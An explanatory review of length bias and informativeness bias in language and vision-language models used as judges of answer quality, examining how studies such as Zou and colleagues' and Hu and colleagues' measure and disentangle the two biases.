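# Informativeness bias and length bias in automated preference judgements by language and vision-language models

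## What are length bias and informativeness bias, and why are they hard to tell apart?

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often need to know which of two answers to the same question is better. A program can check answers to arithmetic or multiple-choice questions against a key, but open-ended requests, such as explaining a chart, have no key. Paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so many developers use another model, called a judge. The judge is a language model or, for questions about pictures, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

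Judges often favour the longer answer, a tendency researchers call length bias. They also often favour the answer that contains more information, even when some of it is wrong, and this is called informativeness bias. Giving more information usually takes more words, so the two biases tend to produce the same verdicts. Perhaps length itself doesn't affect judges, and long answers win only because they contain more information.

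### Judges, labels and win rates

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the method that most later work follows. In a pairwise comparison, a language model receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Their strongest judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this method the dominant way of evaluating language models and cite hundreds of documented commercial deployments.

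Many of these verdicts go into benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to rank models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. The model under evaluation and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction, and a judge compares the two answers. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so a model exactly as good as the baseline scores 50%. Newer benchmarks keep this design. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports results on one of them, Arena-Hard-v2, with GPT-4.1 as the main judge. Developers also use verdicts as rewards in training, adjusting a model toward the kind of answer the judge picks. If the judge overrates long answers, the model will learn to write them.

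A win rate scores the model that wrote the answers, so scoring the judge requires human preference labels, which record which answer people chose. The judge's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it picks the same answer as people. For *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 4,414 image-instruction pairs, and six team members labelled the answers after being told to ignore length. GPT-4V, the best judge they tried, reached 77% accuracy, excluding ties.

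### The two biases

Zheng and colleagues defined length bias, which they called verbosity bias, as favouring long, wordy answers even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate. A longer answer is sometimes better, and a judge is then right to pick it. The score for length bias therefore compares a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right.

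Raw counts of how often the longer text wins are easier to find, but they disagree. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, and the correlation between extra length and winning was about 0.25. Norman and colleagues found that a similar correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested on chat answers. The material and prompts differed, so both results may well be right. But neither correlation accounts for whether the longer text deserved to win, so neither is a clean measure of bias.

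Informativeness bias is a tendency to prefer the more informative answer over the correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), the study that bears most directly on how the two biases are related, gives the clearest example. A photograph shows a park with a bench, and the question asks for the park's name. One answer states that the name cannot be seen, while the other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators chose the first answer, but the model acting as judge chose the second. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the image gives no clue to the name. The model could therefore read the image correctly, but it did not apply that reading when comparing the two answers.

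People can make this mistake too. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in their benchmarks and corrected them by hand. In one of these errors, which looks a lot like the park case, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a photograph over one that said there were too many to count, although there were plainly far more than 27.

A preference for detail is not necessarily a fault, because standard judging prompts ask for depth and level of detail alongside accuracy, and people usually like detail too. In the pairs that Zou and colleagues took from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, people preferred the less informative answer only 32% of the time. Always picking the more informative answer, without using the image, would therefore agree with people on 68% of pairs. GPT-4o agreed with them on 66% when given the image, so overall accuracy can hide the bias almost completely.

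### Three meanings of "informative"

Researchers in this area use "informative" in at least three ways, and a judge could be biased in one sense and not in another.

Zou and colleagues use "informativeness" to mean richness, or how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanation, facts, context or examples, regardless of whether the answer is true. They take the idea from two earlier works. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, counts an answer as informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question, so "No comment" is truthful but uninformative. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) use the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, to which "7 years of bad luck" is an informative but false answer. The most truthful model that Lin and colleagues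 tested gave false but informative answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for a person.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* that adding training examples with fuller, more helpful answers made a small model's answers more helpful but less often true. Removing facts unfamiliar to the model from the training examples made its answers less helpful but more often true. A trade-off between richness and truth can therefore arise in the model that writes the answers, before any judge sees them.

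Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate by conditional entropy, roughly how much the text contains that could not be predicted from the question. It differs from length because writing out the same answer three times triples the length without adding any information mass.

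*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) measures the specificity of image descriptions, meaning how well a description picks out its own image from a set of others. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it fits fewer images. Truth does matter for this measure, because a false detail makes a description a worse match for its own image.

Richness, information mass and specificity can differ widely within a single answer. Suppose a photograph shows a black Labrador asleep on a green sofa with a slipper under its chin. Asked what the dog is doing, a model answers, "Max the beagle is resting after his walk." The answer is rich because it gives a name, a breed and a reason when "sleeping" would have been enough. Its information mass is probably small, because it has only eight words and a longer answer would most likely contain more. Its specificity is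 poor, because it fits photographs of beagles better than it fits this one. A judge that preferred this answer to "It is sleeping" would show informativeness bias in Zou and colleagues' sense, but not a preference for specific descriptions.

### Long or short, rich or poor

An answer can be long or short and, separately, rich or poor in information, which gives four combinations. The table shows an example of each, all answering the same question about the same Labrador. Both long answers have 28 words and both short ones have nine. The two rich answers give the same facts as each other, and so do the two poor ones.

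| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | The dog in this picture, which is a black Labrador, is at present asleep, and it is lying on a green sofa with a slipper underneath its chin. | In this picture, what we can see is a dog, and the dog that we can see in this picture is at present in the process of sleeping. |
| **Short** | Black Labrador asleep on green sofa, slipper under chin. | The dog in the picture is asleep just now. |

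Ordinary answers fall mostly into two of these cells, long and rich or short and poor, because writers with more to say tend to use more words. Zou and colleagues note that the more informative answer is usually the longer one, and Hu and colleagues found that information mass rises with word count in GPT-4's answers. The pattern is weaker for specificity. Kapur and colleagues found that captions written by people grew more specific as they grew longer, while captions written by a model did not. The strength of the link between length and informativeness therefore depends on who wrote the answers and on what "informative" means.

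Some of the best-known evidence does not separate the two biases. Dubois and colleagues showed that changing only the instruction could move one model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 64.3%. One instruction asked for as much detail as possible, and the other asked for brevity with only the necessary information. The answers therefore changed in both length and content, and the judge may have responded to either, although the result is often taken as a demonstration of length bias. The *Guardian* summaries have a milder version of the problem. When Zarei and colleagues held the summaries to a fixed length budget, the longer one's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%, but shortening a summary can also remove facts.

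More data of the same kind would not help much. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a closely related difficulty with AlpacaEval, where estimating the effect of length on a model's win rate requires at least some long and some short answers from that model. Separating length from information likewise requires enough answers that are short but informative or long but uninformative, and researchers have to create them if the data contain almost none.

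### Two tests

A little arithmetic shows what those made-to-order answers can settle. Suppose a judge's leaning toward answer A over answer B is

*a* × (extra facts in A) + *b* × (extra words in A)

where *a* is the pull of information and *b* the pull of length. Real judges need not be this simple, but the sum is enough to show the problem. Say that in ordinary answers every extra fact costs ten extra words. A judge with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 responds only to facts. A judge with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.1 responds only to words. On ordinary answers they reach identical verdicts every time. So does a judge with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, which responds to both.

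The equal-length test compares answers in the same row of the table, which have the same length but differ in information. The term in *b* therefore drops out. The judge that responds only to word count shows no preference, and any preference that remains must come from information.

The equal-information test holds information fixed and varies length by moving down a column of the table. The term in *a* then drops out, so any remaining preference must come from length.

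If length bias is a special case of informativeness bias, then *b* is zero and judges prefer long answers only for their content. The preference for length should then disappear in the equal-information test. The equal-length test cannot confirm that *b* is zero, because the judge with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05 still prefers more informative answers when lengths are equal, even though it also favours longer answers for their own sake.

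Zou and colleagues ran a version of the equal-length test. Informativeness bias in GPT-4o fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, and it stayed well above zero in every judge they tried. This is good evidence that informativeness bias is more than just length bias, as they argue in the body of their paper. In a table caption, they go further and call informativeness bias "the root cause of length bias". That does not follow, because finding that *a* stays above zero is not evidence about *b*.

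If anything, the 14-point fall counts against the caption. The researchers equalised lengths by padding the shorter answer with repetition and extra wording, with strict instructions to add no new information. If length had no effect, padding should not have helped the shorter answer. This inference is uncertain because they also discarded pairs whose lengths still differed by more than five words, and the remaining pairs may have been easier. They did not report an equal-information test.

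Other studies have tested text judges by lengthening answers without adding information. Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, stretched answers to about 2.8 times their length with filler, and found that some judges preferred the longer version while one leaned toward the shorter.

Holding information fixed is hard, partly because "information" has those several meanings. The padding prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) specifies text about 50% longer with no new facts, but it allows additional examples that restate existing points. Zou and colleagues count examples toward richness, so an answer padded this way may be richer by their definition even though its facts stay the same. Padding can also make an answer worse. When Hu and colleagues had a judge compare original answers with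 versions that repeated the same text three times, the repeated versions won less than half the time. If a judge shows no preference in such a test, length may have no effect on its choices, or a bias towards length may be offset by a similar bias against repetition.

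## How can a judge's preference for informativeness be measured apart from length?

Zou and colleagues first measured both biases on ordinary pairs of answers, before changing the length of any answer. They grouped the same pairs once by which answer was more informative and once by which was longer, then compared each judge's accuracy across the groups.

### Sorting the pairs

Each pair comes with an image, a question and a record of which answer people preferred. The data do not show which answer is more informative, so GPT-4o supplies that label. It receives the question and the two answers but not the image, because an answer's informativeness, unlike its correctness, can be judged without it. Standard judging prompts list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. The labelling prompt drops accuracy, keeps the other four, and tells GPT-4o to disregard whether the answers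 are correct. GPT-4o then writes a sentence or two of explanation and names one answer, with no option to declare a tie.

Comparing this label with the human preference sorts the pairs into two subsets. Pairs where people preferred the more informative answer form the informativeness-driven subset. Pairs where they preferred the less informative answer form the correctness-driven subset, on the assumption that they rejected the more informative one for being wrong.

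In one pair, both answers describe a photograph of a cat on a laptop. The first mentions a black cat with white fur on its belly, sprawled across the keyboard. The second adds that the cat's ears are pricked and that its fur contrasts with the silver computer, but the computer is black. People preferred the first answer. If GPT-4o labels the second as more informative, the pair is correctness-driven, and a judge that picks the second is wrong.

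The judge under test sees everything, including the image, and picks the better answer in each pair. Its two scores are differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

IB = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one

LB = accuracy where people preferred the longer answer − accuracy where they preferred the shorter one

Both scores run from −100 to 100. A judge that always picks the more informative answer is right on every informativeness-driven pair and wrong on every correctness-driven pair, so its IB is 100. A perfect judge has an IB of 0, but so does a judge that picks at random, because it is right half the time in both subsets. An IB near 0 therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

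### Where the human preferences come from

The preferences come from two benchmarks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* supplies 7,756 pairs, on tasks from captioning to mathematics. The other 1,247 come from *VL-RewardBench*, which Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed to be hard. For general questions, and for questions that can lead models to describe things not in the image, they ran four small models as judges and kept a pair only if all four got it wrong. Human reviewers then cut the remaining 3,785 pairs to 932, and the researchers added 318 pairs on reasoning problems.

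The filter made the pairs much harder to judge. Gemini models agreed with the labels on more than 95% of pairs drawn at random with the same mix of tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge on the benchmark, averaged 62.5% across its three task categories. If the small judges shared a preference for detailed answers, the filter will also have raised the share of pairs in which the detailed answer is wrong. A higher share does not directly change IB, because IB compares accuracy within each subset. But the filter may have made one subset harder than the other, so IB on *VL-RewardBench* is a poor measure of how biased a judge would be on ordinary answers.

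The benchmark does have cleaner preferences than *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. Li and colleagues discarded general and hallucination pairs in which both answers were wrong, and those in which both were right and differed only in style, such as wordiness. When people preferred the less informative answer in the remaining pairs, it was very probably because the other answer was wrong. This is less certain in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, whose annotators had to ignore length but could still mark an answer down for going off topic. A judge that picks the more informative answer in such a pair disagrees with people about relevance rather than truth, but the disagreement still adds to IB.

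For the reasoning problems, Li and colleagues paired only answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%. Across the whole benchmark, the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers centred on zero, so always picking the longer answer should score close to 50%. Li and colleagues made no similar adjustment for informativeness.

Zou and colleagues do not say how many human preferences they corrected in the two benchmarks. When people had preferred a detailed but false answer, as with the 27 flags, the correction moves the pair from the informativeness-driven subset to the correctness-driven one. A judge that picked the false answer counted as right before the correction and as wrong after it, so such corrections tend to raise IB.

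That is what should happen if the corrections are sound, but one of the four published examples is doubtful. The question asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers recommend pushing it left, and annotators preferred the one with the longer explanation. Zou and colleagues count this preference as an error because, they write, the longer answer wrongly places the flag to the left of the car. But if the flag is not to the left, the shorter answer is also wrong to recommend pushing the car that way.

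### Checking GPT-4o's labels

Both subsets depend on GPT-4o's labels, so the researchers checked these against human judgements. They drew 100 random pairs from each benchmark and asked annotators to pick the more informative answer from the text alone, using the same rubric. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 91% of the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and 94% of those from *VL-RewardBench*. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 and 0.88 respectively. Chance agreement is about 50% when there are two answers, so 91% agreement is 41 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 0.82.

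These agreement rates are high. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* is probably between 84% and 95%. But the check shows only that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do. If both people and GPT-4o tend to mistake long answers for informative ones, they would agree even when both are wrong.

GPT-4o is also one of the judges under test. The criteria it uses to assess informativeness may also affect which answer it prefers, which would raise its own IB relative to other models'. This cannot explain the bias as a whole, because other models show it too. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, has a higher IB on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* than GPT-4o (60.2 against 59.0).

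The researchers also tested whether the scores depended on which pairs were in each subset. They recalculated them on random samples containing 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each subset, with ten draws for each of the 16 combinations. The scores varied little, as expected with thousands of pairs. By the usual formula, GPT-4o's IB on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* has a margin of error of only about two points. However, resampling cannot reveal errors in the labels, because every draw uses the same labels.

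### The scores

On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, every judge was much more accurate when people had preferred the more informative answer. The table gives Zou and colleagues' results, with accuracy in per cent and both biases in percentage points.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, richer answer preferred | Accuracy, poorer answer preferred | IB | LB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
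| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

When people preferred the less informative answer, each of these judges agreed with them less than half the time. IB was similar on *VL-RewardBench* for GPT-4o (58.6) and Llama (55.4), but lower for Gemini (31.6).

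Overall accuracy conceals most of this, because it is the average of a judge's two accuracies, weighted by the size of the subsets. For GPT-4o, with 32% of pairs correctness-driven, it is

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4

If the subsets were equal in size, GPT-4o would score (85.3 + 26.3) / 2 = 55.8%, and the score for always picking the more informative answer would fall from 68% to 50%. In general,

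overall accuracy = accuracy on informativeness-driven pairs − *s* × IB

where *s* is the share of correctness-driven pairs. Raising that share by ten percentage points costs GPT-4o 5.9 points of accuracy, and it falls below 50% once correctness-driven pairs make up about 60% of the data.

Zou and colleagues confirmed the pattern by discarding pairs to change the mix. When the subsets were equal in size, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, which Zou and colleagues argue is closer to the judges' real performance. That claim seems too strong, because a judge's accuracy in use depends on how often the richer of the answers it compares is the worse one, and this will vary between uses. A balanced set is good for comparing judges because it removes the advantage of habitually picking the richer answer, but it does not predict how accurate they will be in practice.

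### What a high IB can mean

A simple model helps show what IB measures. Suppose a judge can verify which answer is correct in a fraction *q* of pairs, and always picks the correct answer in those pairs. In the remaining pairs, it must choose on some other basis.

If a judge picks the richer answer whenever it fails to verify, it is right on every informativeness-driven pair. On correctness-driven pairs it is right only when it verifies, so its accuracy there is *q*, the fraction of pairs it verifies, and its IB is 1 − *q*. If it guesses instead, its accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 in both subsets and its IB is 0. Two judges that each verify 20% of pairs could therefore have IBs of 80 and 0 percentage points, because IB depends on both how often a judge fails to verify and what it does when it fails.

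Real judges probably fall somewhere between these cases. Let *r* be the probability that a judge picks the richer answer when it cannot verify. Then

accuracy on informativeness-driven pairs = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

accuracy on correctness-driven pairs = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

IB = (1 − *q*)(2*r* − 1)

Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1 gives *q*, so both quantities can be estimated from the table. For GPT-4o, *q* is 0.853 + 0.263 − 1, or about 0.12, and *r* is about 0.83. Gemini-2.5-Flash has a higher *q*, about 0.19, and a lower *r*, about 0.75.

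Zou and colleagues are right that Phi-4-multimodal shows the least informativeness bias (IB) of the five judges, but it is also the least accurate. Its IB is low because its *r* is only about 0.66, which is closer to guessing. Its *q*, about 0.08, is also the lowest in the table.

These estimates are rough because they assume that a judge verifies equally often in both subsets, and they treat any cause of agreement with people besides richness as verification. A judge with a low *q* may still be able to check, as the park example showed.

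The model also assumes that a judge never picks an answer it has found to be wrong. Standard prompts make this doubtful, because four of their five criteria are the ones Zou and colleagues use to define informativeness. A judge that weighted all five equally might notice an error and still pick the more informative answer.

### Does IB measure anything beyond length?

IB and LB differ in the table. They would be equal if the more informative answer were always the longer one, because sorting by informativeness and sorting by length would then produce the same subsets. But the more informative answer is usually longer, so a judge that responds to only one of the two properties will still show some of the other bias.

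Suppose a judge's accuracy depends only on whether people preferred the longer answer, and they did so in 80% of informativeness-driven pairs and 30% of correctness-driven pairs. The judge's IB would then be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 times its LB. The real percentages may be different, but the multiplier can never exceed 1, so such a judge's IB cannot be larger than its LB. All five judges in the table have a larger IB than LB, so length alone cannot explain their choices.

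Conversely, if a judge's accuracy depended only on which answer was more informative, its LB would be a fixed fraction of its IB, and that fraction would be the same for every judge because it depends only on the pairs. In the table, the ratio of LB to IB ranges from 0.24 for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 0.65 for Phi-4-multimodal. Length therefore seems to affect at least some judges in a way that the informativeness label does not capture.

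This second inference is weaker because the label records which answer is richer but not by how much. Longer answers may be richer by a wider margin, and some judges may respond to that margin more strongly than others.

### Assumptions behind the score

Zou and colleagues write that human IB is obviously 0 because people are right 100% of the time in both subsets. People score 100% only because they are scored against their own labels, and a second person would not agree with those labels perfectly. When Li and colleagues had annotators label the same 100 pairs, kappa between different annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 85% of pairs.

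The second person's IB would depend on where the disagreements fell. If they were equally common in both subsets, it would be 0. If they all fell on correctness-driven pairs, in a benchmark with the same mix as *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, it would be about 47. The actual score is probably much less extreme, but these data don't show that a typical person would score 0. Zou and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics section that human annotators are subject to bias.

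Ties are another difficulty. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* allowed them, and counting them lowers GPT-4V's agreement with people from 77% to 64%. Zou and colleagues' formulas need one preferred answer and one more informative answer in every pair, so GPT-4o has to choose one as more informative even when the two are about equal. If it chooses more or less at random, these pairs fall into either subset by chance and pull IB toward 0. If a fifth of pairs were like this, an IB of 60 among the rest would come out below 50. If GPT-4o instead picks the longer answer in close cases, IB would include some of the judge's response to length and could look larger.

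The labelling prompt also departs from the definition it is supposed to apply. It defines informativeness as relevance, completeness and conciseness rather than richness, and asks whether the answer avoids "unnecessary details or digressions". It tells GPT-4o to focus on helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail only after that.

Suppose the question is what a Labrador is doing, and the answers are "It is asleep" and "It is asleep on a green sofa with a slipper under its chin". The second is more informative by the paper's definition, but GPT-4o could reasonably choose the first under the prompt's definition, because the extra details don't help answer the question. Including conciseness in the prompt's definition probably helps to separate informativeness from length, since it discourages GPT-4o from rewarding padding. But it also makes the label a less faithful measure of richness, and the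 human check could not reveal this because the annotators used the same rubric.

Researchers can also ask judges about informativeness directly. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small open models this way on answers to chart questions. The models compared answers separately on factual correctness, informativeness (the amount of useful information) and relevance, and they could declare ties. This method separates the criteria, but it does not show which one a judge would follow when they conflict.

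Laskar and colleagues scored length bias by whether a judge's wrong choices tracked answer length. The scores ran from 21.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B to 76.4 for LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was also the most accurate judge in pairwise comparisons. These two results may be connected, because the reference verdicts came from GPT-4o and a larger version of LLaVA-Critic. Any preference for length that a judge shared with those models would have counted as accuracy.

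### When a length test also varies information

A benchmark can also include items designed to test for length bias. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, which has 3,712 pairs, of which 1,610 test "length bias avoidance". These questions have known answers, so the labels do not depend on anyone's taste.

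Some items pair a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with long reasoning that reaches the wrong answer. Others pair short correct reasoning with long incorrect reasoning, or the reverse. The table shows how often several judges picked the correct answer, as a percentage.

| Judge | Bare correct answer, long wrong reasoning | Short correct reasoning, long wrong reasoning | Long correct reasoning, short wrong reasoning |
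|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 60.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5-chat | 9.1 | 42.2 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3 | 61.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.5 | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 4.7 | 97.9 | 6.5 |

The overwhelming preference for longer responses in the first column could reflect either length bias or informativeness bias, because a bare answer is both much shorter and much less informative than a chain of reasoning. The prompt is unlikely to explain the scores, since judges were told to put correctness first and not to prefer longer reasoning by default.

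The choice of questions also affects the score. Chen, Yao and colleagues used a bare answer only where every model they asked to solve the problem failed to produce correct reasoning. A judge can rarely verify the answer to such a question, so *q* is probably close to 0 and the score mostly reflects the fallback. If so, GPT-4o falls back on the reasoned answer about 96% of the time. People who could not solve the problem might well do the same, and reasonably, because a worked solution is usually better evidence than a bare assertion.

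Subtracting the second column from the third gives a score comparable to LB. This score is about 35 for GPT-5-chat but −8 for GPT-4o, which had an LB of 32.9 on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. Even the direction of a judge's length bias can therefore change with the material and the prompt.

The last row of the table shows Qwen3-VL-4B after Chen, Yao and colleagues trained it on about 142,000 preference pairs from public datasets. The trained judge picked the shorter of two chains of reasoning almost regardless of which was correct, giving it a score of −91. Yet it still rejected the bare correct answer, the shortest kind of all, about 95% of the time. Neither a simple preference for shorter text nor one for longer text can explain both results. The judge was probably responding to the lack of reasoning in the bare answers, which is a difference in information.

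## Does a longer answer win because it carries more information?

Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that longer answers win because they usually contain more information, which judges prefer, and not because of length itself. If they are right, then in the earlier formula, where *a* is the effect of an extra fact and *b* the effect of an extra word, *b* is close to zero.

### Desirability plus information mass

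Hu and colleagues start from quality, meaning how well an answer deals with an instruction in the eyes of a particular judge. The judge picks the answer with the higher quality. They then assume that

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Here desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness, is the probability that the judge will accept the answer.

An answer can therefore make up for low desirability with high information mass. In the park example, inventing a name makes the answer less correct but adds information, so a judge that follows this formula could still prefer the answer with the invented name.

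### The experiments

Hu and colleagues used the AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. In the main experiments it also wrote the competing answers, with an extra prompt telling it what kind of answer to give. Without that prompt its win rate is 50% by definition, so any departure from 50% reflects the prompt.

One set of prompts changed the desirability of answers while keeping them close to the original length, which the researchers expected to keep information mass about the same. Five harmful prompts asked for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic, or verbose and full of trivia and unrelated anecdotes. These prompts lowered the win rate to well below 50%. Helpful prompts, which asked for relevant or logical answers, raised the win rate.

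In the same experiment, the answers copied three times won less than half the time. Hu and colleagues attribute this to damaged consistency. The result is their most direct evidence that length alone does not make an answer win.

Another set of prompts varied how much information the answers contained. The concise prompt asked for only the most crucial points, while the detailed prompt asked for thorough coverage. Twenty-five people who worked with language models also compared the answers. The table gives the win rates against the baseline, in per cent.

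| Prompt | GPT-4 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 15.96 | 10.81 |
| None | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Detailed | 65.83 | 61.61 |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.16 | 66.70 |

Information mass rose in the same order, from concise to original to detailed answers. Ten reward models, which developers use in training to score single answers, also ranked the three kinds this way.

Hu and colleagues wrote the "Quality Enhancement" prompt to raise both parts of the formula at once. It specifies a richly detailed response in which every part is relevant and logical. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.00% to 70.16%, and on five other sets of instructions by between 9 and 23 points. It also raised the win rates of other models, including Llama 3 70B, which went from 34.32% to 56.50% on AlpacaEval.

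The prompt works, but its success does little to explain why long answers win, because the prompt changes length, information and desirability together. Most of the gain probably comes from asking for detail, since the detailed prompt alone already reached 65.83%.

### What a mediation test would need

Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate "primarily through information mass". In statistical terms, they claim that information mass is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another.

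The formula with *a* and *b* makes the claim precise. Suppose each extra word brings α extra facts. One more word then shifts the judge's leaning by

*a*α + *b*

where *a*α is the indirect effect, through information, and *b* is the direct effect of length. Complete mediation means that *b* is zero.

Hu and colleagues have evidence that longer answers have more information mass and that answers with more information mass win more often. Both can be true when *b* is well above zero, as it is for the earlier judge with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05. At one fact for every ten words, half of the gain that judge gives an extra word comes from information and half from length alone. Yet that judge would also rank detailed answers above original ones and original ones above concise ones.

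A mediation test would need answers whose length and information vary separately, and a measure of information that does not depend on length. It would also need a measure of desirability, because a prompt that adds information may improve or damage the answer in other ways. With length, information and desirability measured for each pair of answers, researchers could fit the formula to the judge's verdicts and test whether *b* differs from zero.

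The direction of causation between length and information also matters. The detailed prompt asks for content, which makes the answer longer, so length may be a by-product with no effect on the judge. Length causes the added information only when someone asks for a longer answer and the model finds more to say to fill it. A judge with *b* = 0 would behave the same way in both cases, but only in the second would length affect preference through information.

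The copied answers come closest to testing length separately from information, although a dislike of repetition may have hidden a preference for length. Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4 as a judge, but the copied answers had a significantly higher win rate when the smaller Llama 3 8B was the judge. Hu and colleagues attribute this to stronger length bias in weaker models. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that length affects judgements only through information, since by their own reasoning the copies contain no more information.

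Their account of where the bias comes from raises a similar difficulty. In 14 preference datasets, mostly used for training, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They suggest that reward models learn this "spurious correlation" and treat length as if it mattered. A model that learned this would respond to length itself, so its *b* would be above zero.

### How to compute information mass

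The argument depends heavily on how Hu and colleagues measure information. They call their measure conditional entropy but do not give a formula. They cite John von Neumann's book on quantum mechanics and a preprint on matrix entropy, *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024). *Diff-eRank* sets out the matrix entropy calculation in full.

A language model reads a text and turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The researcher subtracts the average vector from each one and rescales the results to length 1. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix of these vectors, which records how they spread out in different directions. Its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, give the share of the spread along each independent direction, and they add up to 1. The matrix entropy is

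*H* = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

*H* is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction, and log *k* if they spread evenly over *k* directions. A text therefore has high entropy when the model represents its tokens in many different ways.

After subtracting the average, the vectors for *N* tokens can span at most *N* − 1 directions, so *H* cannot exceed log(*N* − 1). If each word in the four answers about the sleeping Labrador counts as one token, the limit in natural logarithms is log 8 ≈ 2.1 for the nine-word answers and log 27 ≈ 3.3 for the 28-word ones. Both long answers have the same limit, although one is full of facts and the other contains almost no information.

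A higher limit on the entropy does not necessarily raise the entropy itself. If a copied passage produced exactly the same vectors as the original, the covariance matrix would not change, so *H* would stay the same, as Hu and colleagues need it to for their copied answers. But a language model's vectors depend on the preceding text, so the second copy of a sentence will usually have somewhat different vectors from the first.

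The more familiar Shannon entropy has a related problem. For a single answer, the corresponding quantity is the sum of how surprising each token is, given the question and the tokens before it. Surprise is never negative, so adding words cannot lower the total. With either measure, some of the link between length and "information" may come from how the measure is calculated.

Neither measure accounts for whether the text is true or useful. An answer full of unrelated anecdotes could easily have higher entropy than a direct one. Hu and colleagues define information mass relative to the instruction, but Wei and colleagues' formula has no separate term for the instruction.

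In Hu and colleagues' figures, the measure closely follows length. For AdapAlpaca, their benchmark that compares answers of similar length, they had GPT-4 answer each AlpacaEval instruction at five lengths. The table shows the averages and the win rate against the usual baseline.

| Average words | Average entropy | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.73 |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.34 |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.58 |
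| 708 | 0.622 | 71.20 |
| 913 | 0.635 | 66.98 |

Entropy rises quickly at first and then more slowly, much as the logarithm of length does. Across the five rows, its correlation with the logarithm of the word count is 0.997. Some of this increase is probably real information, since GPT-4 presumably does say more in longer answers. But if individual answers followed the same pattern as closely, the effects of entropy and length would be almost impossible to separate, because a regression containing both would have standard errors about 14 times as large as if the two were unrelated. Individual answers probably vary more than these averages, and a mediation test would have to use that variation.

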